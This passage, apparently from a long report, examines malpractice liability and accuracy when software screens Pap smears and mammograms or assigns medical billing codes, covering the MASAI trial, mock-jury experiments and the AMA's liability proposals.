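The five-year review contributed to a sharp rise in lawsuits after 1992. It was meant to teach laboratories which patterns they tended to overlook, but Barbara Crothers, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that such reviews sometimes find something atypical in 50 to 90% of the old slides. In Rhode Island, the health department made one hospital rescreen a series of slides and correct its reports. Fifteen lawsuits followed, some from women who did not have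 cervical cancer. By 1994, according to Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk*, smears accounted for a third of malpractice cases in this branch of pathology and 77% of the money paid out.

In principle, a patient still had to prove that the laboratory fell below the standard of care, but pathologists complained that in practice any miss could lose a case. The pathologist DeMay, quoted in CancerNetwork's *Could Lawsuits Kill Inexpensive Imperfect Pap Test*, called this a "zero-error standard by default". He thought a laboratory might aim to miss only 5 to 10% of abnormal smears, but considered anything below 15 to 20% a realistic standard. Even a laboratory that met the stricter goal would miss 50 to 100 of every 1,000 abnormal smears, and a single judgment could cost $750,000.

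Some missed abnormalities are beyond any reader's control. A lesion high in the cervical canal may shed few cells, and blood or inflammation can hide them. Other misses depend on judgement, since small high-grade cells can look like normal cells from the womb. Hindsight makes both kinds look like carelessness. Someone who knows that the patient developed cancer will search the slide until they find an abnormal cell, while the original reader had five minutes and no particular reason to suspect that slide.

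DeMay wanted courts to judge an error by the laboratory's overall record. That would protect good laboratories from bad luck, but it would also excuse a careless reading by a laboratory whose other work was sound.

### Blinded re-reading

The College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology proposed a more direct remedy in 1998. Their guidelines call for mixing the disputed slide with other normal and abnormal slides and giving the set to several reviewers who do not know which slide is in dispute. Under the guidelines, the laboratory is at fault only if the reviewers consistently find a significant abnormality that it missed. Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped write the guidelines, compares this to a police line-up.

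How well this works depends on the number of reviewers and on how many must agree. Suppose 80% of competent readers would catch the abnormality on one slide, and only 40% would catch it on another. It seems fair to blame the laboratory for missing the first but not the second. The chance that the reviewers blame it is:

| Agreement needed | Slide that 40% would catch | Slide that 80% would catch |
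|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 reviewers | 6% | 51% |
| 2 of 3 reviewers | 35% | 90% |
| 7 of 10 reviewers | 5% | 88% |

If all three reviewers on a panel must agree before the laboratory is blamed, the panel clears it of about half the misses that most readers would have avoided. If two of the three are enough, the panel blames it for about a third of the misses that most readers would also have made. Ten reviewers do much better but cost more. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, used the two-of-three rule to audit smears from Poland's screening programme, adding two other slides for each one under investigation. Using three reviewers is a reasonable way to save money in an audit, which produces a statistic, but less so in a trial about one slide.

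American courts have not required expert witnesses to review slides blind. Christina Adams had five smears between 2006 and 2008, all read by LabCorp, a laboratory company, and learned in 2009 that she had cervical cancer that had already spread. Her expert, Dorothy Rosenthal, knew the diagnosis when she reviewed the slides for about 90 minutes and concluded that the cytotechnologists had missed cells they should have seen. The trial judge excluded her evidence because the review was not blinded. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014) and sent the case back without deciding whether LabCorp had been negligent.

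The appeal judges held that a profession cannot set the standard of proof for lawsuits against its own members. They noted that the guidelines required only the patient's side to use blinded review, and that LabCorp's own expert had not done a blinded review either. They considered hindsight bias a matter for lawyers to expose in cross-examination and for the jury to weigh. Rosenthal's standard was what she would expect of a cytotechnologist who had graduated the day before, not perfection.

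The judges had good reason to reject a one-sided rule written by potential defendants. But blinded review is the better way to find out whether a careful reader would have seen the cells. Cross-examination is a weak substitute, because Rosenthal could not know how she would have read the slides if she had not known the diagnosis. Austin points out that the ruling does not stop either side from commissioning a blinded review and showing the jury the result.

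By the time of the ruling, smear claims had become much rarer. The largest American insurer of doctors received an average of 19.7 a year in 1995–1997 and 1.4 a year in 2004–2010. Austin notes that the fall followed the guidelines but may have had other causes, and Crothers attributes it mainly to automation and cleaner slides. The remaining claims were expensive, averaging $596,455 between 1999 and 2010.

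### What a 10% recheck can catch

The compulsory recheck catches few of these misses. In *Significant reduction in the rate of false negative cervical smears* (1997), researchers re-examined 9,666 supposedly negative smears with computer assistance and found precancerous lesions in 127, or 1.3%. At that rate, 10,000 negative slides include 130 misses. A laboratory that rechecks 1,000 of the slides at random will recheck about 13 of the misses and leave the other 117 unchecked.

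The checkers then miss most of the 13. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial and found that routine rechecking missed 73% of abnormal slides, more than three times the rate for first readings. This is probably because abnormal slides are rare and because one reader has already missed the ones that remain. At that rate, the recheck finds three or four of the 130 lesions that first readers missed, or 2.7%.

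The recheck is also a poor sampling audit. A laboratory that relied on its results would estimate 3.5 misses per 1,000 negative slides, when the true figure is 13. It cannot easily identify a bad reader either. Someone who misses twice as many lesions as a typical colleague would have about seven misses caught per 10,000 negative slides, but the colleague would have seven or more caught about one time in fifteen by chance.

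Rechecking can catch more missed abnormalities if a machine chooses the slides. AutoPap, a device from the American company NeoPath, scanned each slide and scored how likely it was to be abnormal. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested it on 14,914 slides. The top-scoring 10% contained 35% of all misses, and 52% of those involving a definite precancerous lesion or worse. Patten worked for NeoPath, but Renshaw and colleagues also found a large benefit. Rechecking guided by AutoPap caught 80 abnormal slides, against 11 for the routine method, and missed only 34%.

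Applied to the same 10,000 negative slides, these figures give:

| Slides rechecked | Misses among them | Found if checkers miss 73% | Found if checkers miss 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 1,000 with the highest scores | 46 | 12 | 30 |
| All 10,000 | 130 | 35 | 86 |

The studies counted slightly different abnormalities, so these numbers are approximate. Good checkers who recheck 1,000 well-chosen slides find almost as many lesions as ordinary checkers would by rechecking all 10,000, but 100 of the 130 missed lesions still go undetected.

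### Releasing slides that nobody has read

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved AutoPap in September 1995, as a replacement for random selection in the quality-control recheck. In Vivo (1996) reported that the agency in charge of the laboratory rules accepted this use in March 1996. NeoPath also wanted laboratories to be able to report some slides as negative without a human reading them. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* records that the FDA's advisers rejected this in September 1996 and asked for studies comparing the device directly with human readers.

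NeoPath returned with a trial of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, AutoPap missed less disease and raised fewer false alarms than the usual practice. The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported that the advisers voted 8–0 in favour this time, with conditions.

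The FDA approved AutoPap for this use on 5 May 1998. According to BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could release up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully without human review, but had to select at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high-risk. At those limits, people would read 750 slides from a batch of 1,000 once and 150 of them again, for a total of 900 readings, compared with about 1,100 under the ordinary rules.

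The best independent test was *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British randomised trial of two automated systems using smears from 72,837 women. One system, FocalPoint (formerly AutoPap), marked 22% of slides as needing no review, and those slides contained 3.1% of the detected cases of moderate or severe precancer or cancer. About 1.5% of the women had such disease, so among 10,000 women FocalPoint would release 2,200 slides without review, including about five of the 150 cases. The same number of slides chosen at random would include 33 cases. Roughly one in 470 released slides would come from a woman with such disease, not counting any cases that both the software and the human readers missed.

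Human review was the weaker part of automated reading. The systems picked out suspicious areas on slides that needed review, and a person judged them. Overall, automated reading found 8% fewer cases than manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the system had shown the reader the abnormal cells and the reader had passed them as normal. Kitchener and colleagues therefore advised against automation in general, although they judged the release of low-risk slides very reliable.

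They also estimated that reading the released slides by hand would be the better use of money only if the health service was willing to pay £2,500, then about $4,000, for each extra case found. An American laboratory also has to account for the cost of lawsuits. If one missed case in a hundred led to a claim of $596,455, each miss would cost almost $6,000 on average, enough to justify reading slides that the British programme could sensibly release.

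### Who gets sued

Pathologists and their laboratories usually bear the liability for an abnormality missed on a smear, and Relias Media reports that patients generally sue the hospital and the referring doctor too. Adams sued LabCorp over its employees' work. Meeting the quota does not prevent a claim. CAP Today describes a lawsuit over smears from a small laboratory that rechecked at least 10% of its normal slides. Every report from that laboratory carried a pathologist's signature, even if no pathologist had seen the slide.

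It is harder to say how a court would treat a slide that a machine released. When AutoPap went on sale, CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* said the device's role in litigation was still unclear. With no human reader to blame, a patient would have to fault the laboratory's use of the device or sue its manufacturer.

### Digital cytology in 2025 and 2026

Newer AI works less independently than AutoPap did in 1998. The main American system is Genius, made by the medical technology company Hologic. The FDA authorised Genius on 31 January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*, and Hologic calls it the first and only digital cytology system with FDA clearance. Genius scans the slide, and a neural network selects 30 images of cells for a person to examine, with up to 30 more in reserve.

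Under the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a qualified person must look at the whole gallery for every slide, and go back to the glass slide if in doubt. That person remains responsible for the interpretation. Genius therefore decides no slides on its own, so its coverage, in the terms used for routing, is zero. The algorithm is locked, so it does not keep learning from new patients. The FDA put Genius in its middle risk class, with special requirements for testing, labelling and training.

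The main saving is time. A Genius review counts as half a slide towards the federal limit, so one person can review 200 a day, or one every 144 seconds over eight hours. In Hologic's study, the 12 cytotechnologists' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the FDA saw no sign that the faster ones were less accurate. But more than a third of the readings were of abnormal slides, compared with about 5% of smears in the British trial. The study therefore provides little evidence of how alert people stay on a day with 200 slides, nearly all of them normal.

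Readers who used Genius recognised 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers as such, against 74.0% with a microscope. They also raised more false alarms. With Genius, the recognition rate rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one of the four sites and fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another. In 96 readings of slides with cancer, people using Genius called four normal and people using a microscope called one normal, a difference too small to show which method misses fewer cancers. A laboratory that adopts the system would do well to measure its own readers' accuracy before doubling their workload.

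BD, which now makes FocalPoint, still advertises the older option of leaving up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides unread. But the successor described in *BD, Techcyte Announce Strategic Collaboration to Offer AI-Based Digital Cervical Cytology System* (2024) would guide human readers, as Genius does.

Changes in screening may also leave fewer slides that are safe to release. *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* describes the Dutch system, in which women are first tested for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and laboratories read smears only from those who test positive. Disease is more common in that group, so the lowest-scoring quarter of their slides would probably contain more disease than the quarter the FDA allowed AutoPap to release.

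## Radiology: routing scans to readers and judging doctors who disagree with software

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A programme can therefore drop the second reader for the scans that software rates safest and still have a doctor look at every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this approach on more than 100,000 women. Its radiologists dismissed most of the software's strongest warnings, usually with good reason. But experiments with mock juries suggest that a doctor who dismisses a correct warning faces more legal risk than one who had no software.

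### How MASAI routed mammograms

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The mammograms of 368 women had no score and got the usual two readings.

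The scale was meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. The software also labelled the riskiest 1.2% as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to call the women in this group back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

On mammograms that scored 8 or more, the software marked the suspicious spots. Readers were supposed to examine the images first and switch on the marks at the end, but they could see the overall score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence them. Readers should raise fewer false alarms when they know a scan is low-risk and overlook less when they know it is high-risk. The design relies on the same suggestibility that causes automation bias when software is wrong.

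### More cancers found with fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These include the cancers that screening missed, so they are the best check on whether the software sent too many dangerous scans to a single reader. The table combines their figures with the earlier ones:

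| | AI support, one or two readers | No AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
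| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than the control group and did 44% fewer readings, with little change in false positives. They made 181 readings per cancer found, compared with 419 in the control group.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them, 82 compared with 93, but that difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, which narrowly rules out the rise of more than 20% that the researchers had set out to exclude. An 18% rise would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

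The benefit of the extra detection is also uncertain. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval before the next screening. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the low-grade early growths that are least likely to become dangerous did not increase. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

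### What MASAI leaves open about removing the reader

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the software's coverage was zero, and the trial could not show how many cancers the software would miss if it cleared women by itself. The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two without it for more than 90% of mammograms.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of the software on past mammograms from Norway. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If radiologists had read only the scans that scored 10, they would have missed the other 12.9%, or about one in eight. With the newer version, they would have missed 6.5%. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, and both versions gave more than half of them a score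 below 10.

A more cautious rule would leave only scans scored 1 to 7 unread. If the scale worked as intended, that would cover about 37,000 women in the AI group and save another 60% of the readings. But if one in 1,000 of those women had a cancer that a radiologist would have spotted, the programme would miss 37 cancers, about half as many as the extra 76 found with AI support.

Radiologists also protected women from the software's false alarms. According to Hernström and colleagues, radiologists called back only 38.9% of the 655 women labelled extra-high risk, rejecting the warning for about 400. The whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers, so at least 318 of those 400 women had no cancer diagnosed before their next screening was due. If the programme had automatically called back all 3,800 women who scored 10, at least 3,380 of them would have had no known cancer, more than four times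 the actual number of false positives.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from readers knowing the score. It also used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and 11 of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Less practised readers might rely on the software more, or be worse at judging which of its warnings to reject.

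Results from other countries were similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons are weaker evidence than MASAI, which AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

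### How mock jurors judge a rejected warning

Radiologists rightly reject hundreds of software warnings, and nobody sues over those. But when a rejected warning turns out to be correct, the patient's lawyer can show that the software had marked the cancer and the doctor overruled it.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University's medical school and his colleagues tested how jurors would react, and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes the two scenarios. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied what the software had found and what the jurors knew about its error rate. These are the shares of jurors who sided with the plaintiff, mostly from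 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*:

| What jurors heard about the software | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use any | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

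The significance levels imply that each figure is based on roughly 100 to 140 jurors. A correct warning from the software raised the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff by 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer, compared with software that also found nothing. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the size of the effect surprised the team.

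When a radiologist missed an abnormality, a warning from the software hurt their defense more than the software's agreement helped it. Jurors were only slightly more lenient when the software had also missed the abnormality than when there was no software, and the difference could be chance. Based on the figures for bleeds, software would make radiologists' misses easier to defend on average only if it had also missed at least 72% of them, so the remaining misses become harder to defend as the software improves.

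Radiologists may still be better off with the software, because they should miss less. Suppose that without it they miss 100 bleeds, every miss goes to trial, and they lose 56.3% of the cases. With it, suppose they miss 77, all of which the software had flagged, and lose 72.9%. They lose about 56 cases either way. Software that prevents more than about 23% of misses would therefore reduce the number of lost cases, as long as a warning on file doesn't encourage more patients to sue.

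Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when they were told the software's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Telling them that the rate was 1% cut the share who sided with the plaintiff from 50.0% to 34.0% in the bleed case. The drop in the lung cancer case, from 63.5% to 56.4%, could be due to chance in groups of this size. Jurors may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such reliable software missed it.

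But the false omission rate is a poor measure of reliability. If 1% of scans show a bleed, even software that calls every scan normal has a false omission rate of only 1%. A court should ask what share of real bleeds the software detects.

If the radiologist rejected a warning, the share of warnings that are false is the more useful figure. Bettelheim reports that experts think evidence of false positives can weaken jurors' belief that the technology is always right. MASAI's results would suit that purpose well, because at least four in five of the extra-high-risk warnings its radiologists rejected were not followed by a cancer diagnosis before the next screening.

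### Looking at the scan twice

The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. Their study appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026 (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The scenario again involved a brain bleed that the software flagged and the radiologist missed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, which made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

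Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a study of nearly 300 mock jurors. Half heard about a radiologist who read a scan once, after the software had flagged it. The others heard about one who read the scan before seeing the software's result and again afterwards. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, but 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading, compared with 53% after two.

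The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist without software. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but a second look seems to remove most of the extra blame. This fits negligence law, since a radiologist who looks twice has taken more care.

Bernstein told AJMC that two looks take longer but reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. If the second look costs $10 and a lost case costs $1 million, cutting the chance of losing by 22 points saves an average of $220,000 for each case that goes to trial. The second look would then pay for itself if more than one scan in 22,000 led to such a trial. The hospital would need to record both readings to be able to prove that the first had taken place.

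A first reading without the software also lets the doctor form an opinion before automation bias can affect it. MASAI's radiologists came close to this: they examined the images before switching on the software's marks, but they already knew the risk score. The mock-jury study doesn't show whether reading the scan both without and with the software would help a radiologist's defense when the software had also missed the bleed.

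### The incentive to over-test

Acting on every warning is an easier way for a radiologist to avoid blame. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and examinations to protect themselves from lawsuits. A scan costs the doctor almost nothing because the patient or insurer pays for it, but the doctor faces the lawsuit. Under the break-even rule, even a warning that is very unlikely to be right therefore seems to the doctor worth following up.

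If radiologists in the MASAI trial had recalled every woman labelled extra-high risk, they would have made about 400 more recalls, an increase of 36%. At least 318 of those women would have had further tests despite having no cancer that came to light before the next screening. False positives would have risen by at least 41%, and the trial would no longer have found that AI support left them almost unchanged. Some of the other women, 82 at most, would have had their cancers found earlier.

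Pressure to agree with software also exists outside radiology and outside jury trials. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had either followed or rejected an AI system's advice about the dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

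| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the software raised a decision's average rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29 points. All four averages are above the midpoint of 4, so respondents tended to accept even the lowest-rated decision as reasonable.

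Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they also gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose, compared with 6.03 for the doctor who followed it. Replacing jurors with experts might not remove the pressure on doctors to agree with the software.

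### How far mock juries predict real verdicts

These experiments show which facts influence jurors better than they predict how often doctors will lose. 2 Minute Medicine notes that the participants received fewer details than real jurors would. In a real trial, experts for both sides would argue about how visible the bleed was and whether finding it sooner would have helped. A radiologist could also explain why the warning looked false, so jurors might give the software less weight amid the other evidence. The share who sided with the plaintiff when there was no software, 56% or 65%, depends on how the researchers wrote the scenario, so the differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves.

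The percentages also count individual opinions, whereas a jury must reach a verdict together. Suppose a jury of 12 follows whichever side most of its members favour at the start. If each juror has a 50% chance of favouring the plaintiff, seven or more will do so in 39% of juries. If the chance is 72.9%, the figure is 92%. A 23-point gap between individuals would become a 53-point gap between juries. Discussion could also reduce the gap, if one juror pointed out that software raises many false alarms, and the experiments can't show which would happen.

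Seeing the scan could make real jurors harsher. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Chicago's Cook County, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. In the cervical smear cases, laboratories could blame hindsight, because experts searched for abnormal cells after the diagnosis. Hindsight is a weaker defence when software marked the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

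Real cases may come soon. Berlin found that the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Even before then, the experiments could change how doctors work. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that beliefs about liability reach doctors through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers, so a doctor may start ordering extra scans without ever going to court.

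### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, wants to move some of this liability to other parties. In an earlier paper, *Issue brief AI state advocacy policy priorities*, it raised the question of what liability doctors face for using AI or not using it. It set out a fuller framework on 29 October 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026).

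The framework gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the argument that doctors should not be relied on to stop AI from harming patients when they do not control how others build and deploy it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework also targets the indemnity clauses in software suppliers' contracts.

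In November the AMA went further and asked for a liability shield. It wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Hospitals, insurers and technology suppliers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

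The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when they had no chance to catch the mistake. Software that sorts incoming patients might rank an urgent case too low without the attending doctor knowing, or it might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. Making the doctor pay in such cases would do little to prevent the next error, whereas the hospital could choose a better product and the developer could fix the fault.

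However, the shield seems to offer little to the radiologists in the mock trials. Their software was right, and the patient was harmed because the radiologist rejected its warning. If lawmakers protected doctors only when a faulty product caused the harm, following a false warning would become legally safer, while rejecting a true one would stay as risky as before. That would strengthen the incentive to over-test. A law could avoid this by also protecting doctors who examine a warning carefully and record a sound reason for rejecting it.

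Hospitals accept part of the AMA's position. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and suppliers to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals struggle to spot flaws in software whose workings they cannot inspect. But the AMA would also hold hospitals responsible for tools they require doctors to use. That is reasonable, because the hospital has then made the decision for the doctor.

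AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device, so its rules would not cover all the AI used in hospitals.

Developers can already use contracts to limit their liability. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now finding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. If a law shielded doctors and other courts followed the Alabama decision, a patient might be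 unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer. Compulsory insurance would not help, because an insurer pays only if the developer is liable. To protect patients, a law that shielded doctors would also have to make developers or hospitals liable.

A shield would also conflict with most people's view of who is to blame. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI suppliers, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is unfair to doctors, because people assume that whoever operates the technology controls it.

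Patients can act on these rules only if they know that software was involved. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that doctors should have to tell patients when AI has meaningfully shaped a diagnosis or treatment decision. This duty would not let patients veto the software or insist on a purely human reading. But a patient who knew that software had examined a scan could ask what it found and learn whether a mistake was the software's or the radiologist's.

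## Medical billing codes: automating up to an accuracy target

A wrong billing code costs money but rarely injures anyone, so medical coding is one of the easier professional tasks to hand to software. If the software bills a visit at too high a level, an insurer or the taxpayer overpays and the hospital may profit.

### How software codes a chart

A medical coder translates the chart, the record of a visit or hospital stay, into standard codes. Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. CPT codes describe what the staff did. For an emergency visit, they include five levels of severity, from 99281 to 99285, and the highest pays the most. For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay a fixed sum that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). One secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia, can move a patient into a group with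 a higher payment.

In autonomous coding, software assigns the codes and sends some charts straight to billing. According to Elion's buyers' guide, a chart goes to a human coder if its confidence score is too low or if it triggers a warning rule. IKS Health sets that threshold at 90% (*Why autonomous coding without oversight creates financial risk*). In their marketing, Fathom offers to automate "upwards of 80%" of a customer's volume (*Medical coding AI*), and Nym promises more than 95% accuracy (*Medical coding simplified*). A hospital would need both the coverage and the error rate to work out how many wrong bills to expect, but neither vendor's page gives both.

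### Where the 95% target comes from

The 95% target seems to be a professional convention, not the result of a study. Geretz (2026), who works for the vendor Nym, attributes it in *Autonomous Coding* to the two main American associations for coders, AHIMA and AAPC. Agrawal (2026), who runs a competing vendor, CombineHealth, reports in *When 95% Medical Coding Accuracy Claims Can Be Misleading!* that AHIMA itself has noted that organisations calculate the figure in different ways.

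Federal enforcement has used a similar threshold since 2001. Healthcare companies that settle fraud cases often sign an integrity agreement, which requires regular audits. Under HHS Office of Inspector General's *Summary of New CIA Claims Review Procedures*, the auditor checks 50 random paid claims. If net overpayments are below 5% of the money the company received for those claims, it doesn't need to do any more that year. This threshold may be unrelated to the coders' target, and it measures money instead of codes. The government doesn't treat 5% as acceptable, as one agreement reproduced by Law Insider expressly states.

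The target may also match the accuracy hospitals thought they were already achieving. In a survey reported in *Benchmarking variation in coding accuracy across the United States* (2003), about 87% of information managers said that fewer than 5% of their records had errors serious enough to change the DRG. But these figures were self-reported, and the survey counted whole records rather than individual codes.

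### What counts as one error

If software gets each code right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a chart with eight codes has no errors is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To get 95% of such charts entirely right, it would need to be 99.4% accurate on each code.

Real errors may not be independent. If 95% of codes are right, the share of error-free charts could be as low as 60% (if no chart has more than one error) or as high as 95% (if the errors all fall in the same few charts). Routing works better when errors cluster, because a reviewer who opens one bad chart can correct several mistakes.

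Suppose an auditor checks 50 charts with eight codes each, for which the hospital received $500,000. Twenty codes are wrong, spread over 15 charts. Four charts were overpaid by $1,500 each and two were underpaid by $500 each. The same audit then gives four different results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Codes that are right | 95% |
| Charts with every code right | 70% |
| Charts paid correctly | 88% |
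| Net overpayment as a share of payments | 1% |

This hospital meets the 95% per-code accuracy target and passes the government's 5% test, even though three in ten charts contain a mistake. Because underpayments offset overpayments in the net figure, it can also hide many coding errors.

A coding accuracy score also depends on whether the auditor penalizes extra codes. ICD10monitor's *Intrigued by Coding Accuracy?* describes a method, which it credits to a 2009 AHIMA publication, that divides the coder's correct codes by the number of codes the reviewer assigned. If the reviewer assigns eight codes and the software finds seven of them but adds two that the chart doesn't support, it scores 7/8, or 87.5%. Deducting the two extra codes lowers the score to 5/8, or 62.5%. Without the deduction, software can raise its score by proposing every code that might apply, even though unsupported codes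 lead to overbilling.

### How accurate language models are

Research suggests that language models tend to propose extra codes. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that a model trained on synthetic clinical records found most of the right codes (high recall) but also proposed too many wrong ones (lower precision). Experts who reviewed its output found that it often identified the clinical point correctly but chose the wrong code. The researchers concluded that such a system could help human coders by suggesting codes, but that experts still had to make the final choice.

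A larger comparison used an easier task. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. A search engine first retrieved likely matches from 73,563 labelled concepts, and the model then picked a code from a classification for primary care. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and ten scored above 0.85. The best included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Coding a whole American hospital chart is harder because the software must first decide which facts to code.

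A model's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers score near misses. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) tested models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, with a second step in which a model checks codes already assigned. It counted exact matches and gave separate credit for codes in the right branch of the ICD-10-CM hierarchy, which helps researchers see where a model goes wrong. A billing department should use the exact-match count, because insurers pay on the exact code.

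None of these studies measured the combined accuracy of autonomous coding and the human coders behind it. A hospital that wants that figure has to test the product on its own charts.

### What the government must prove

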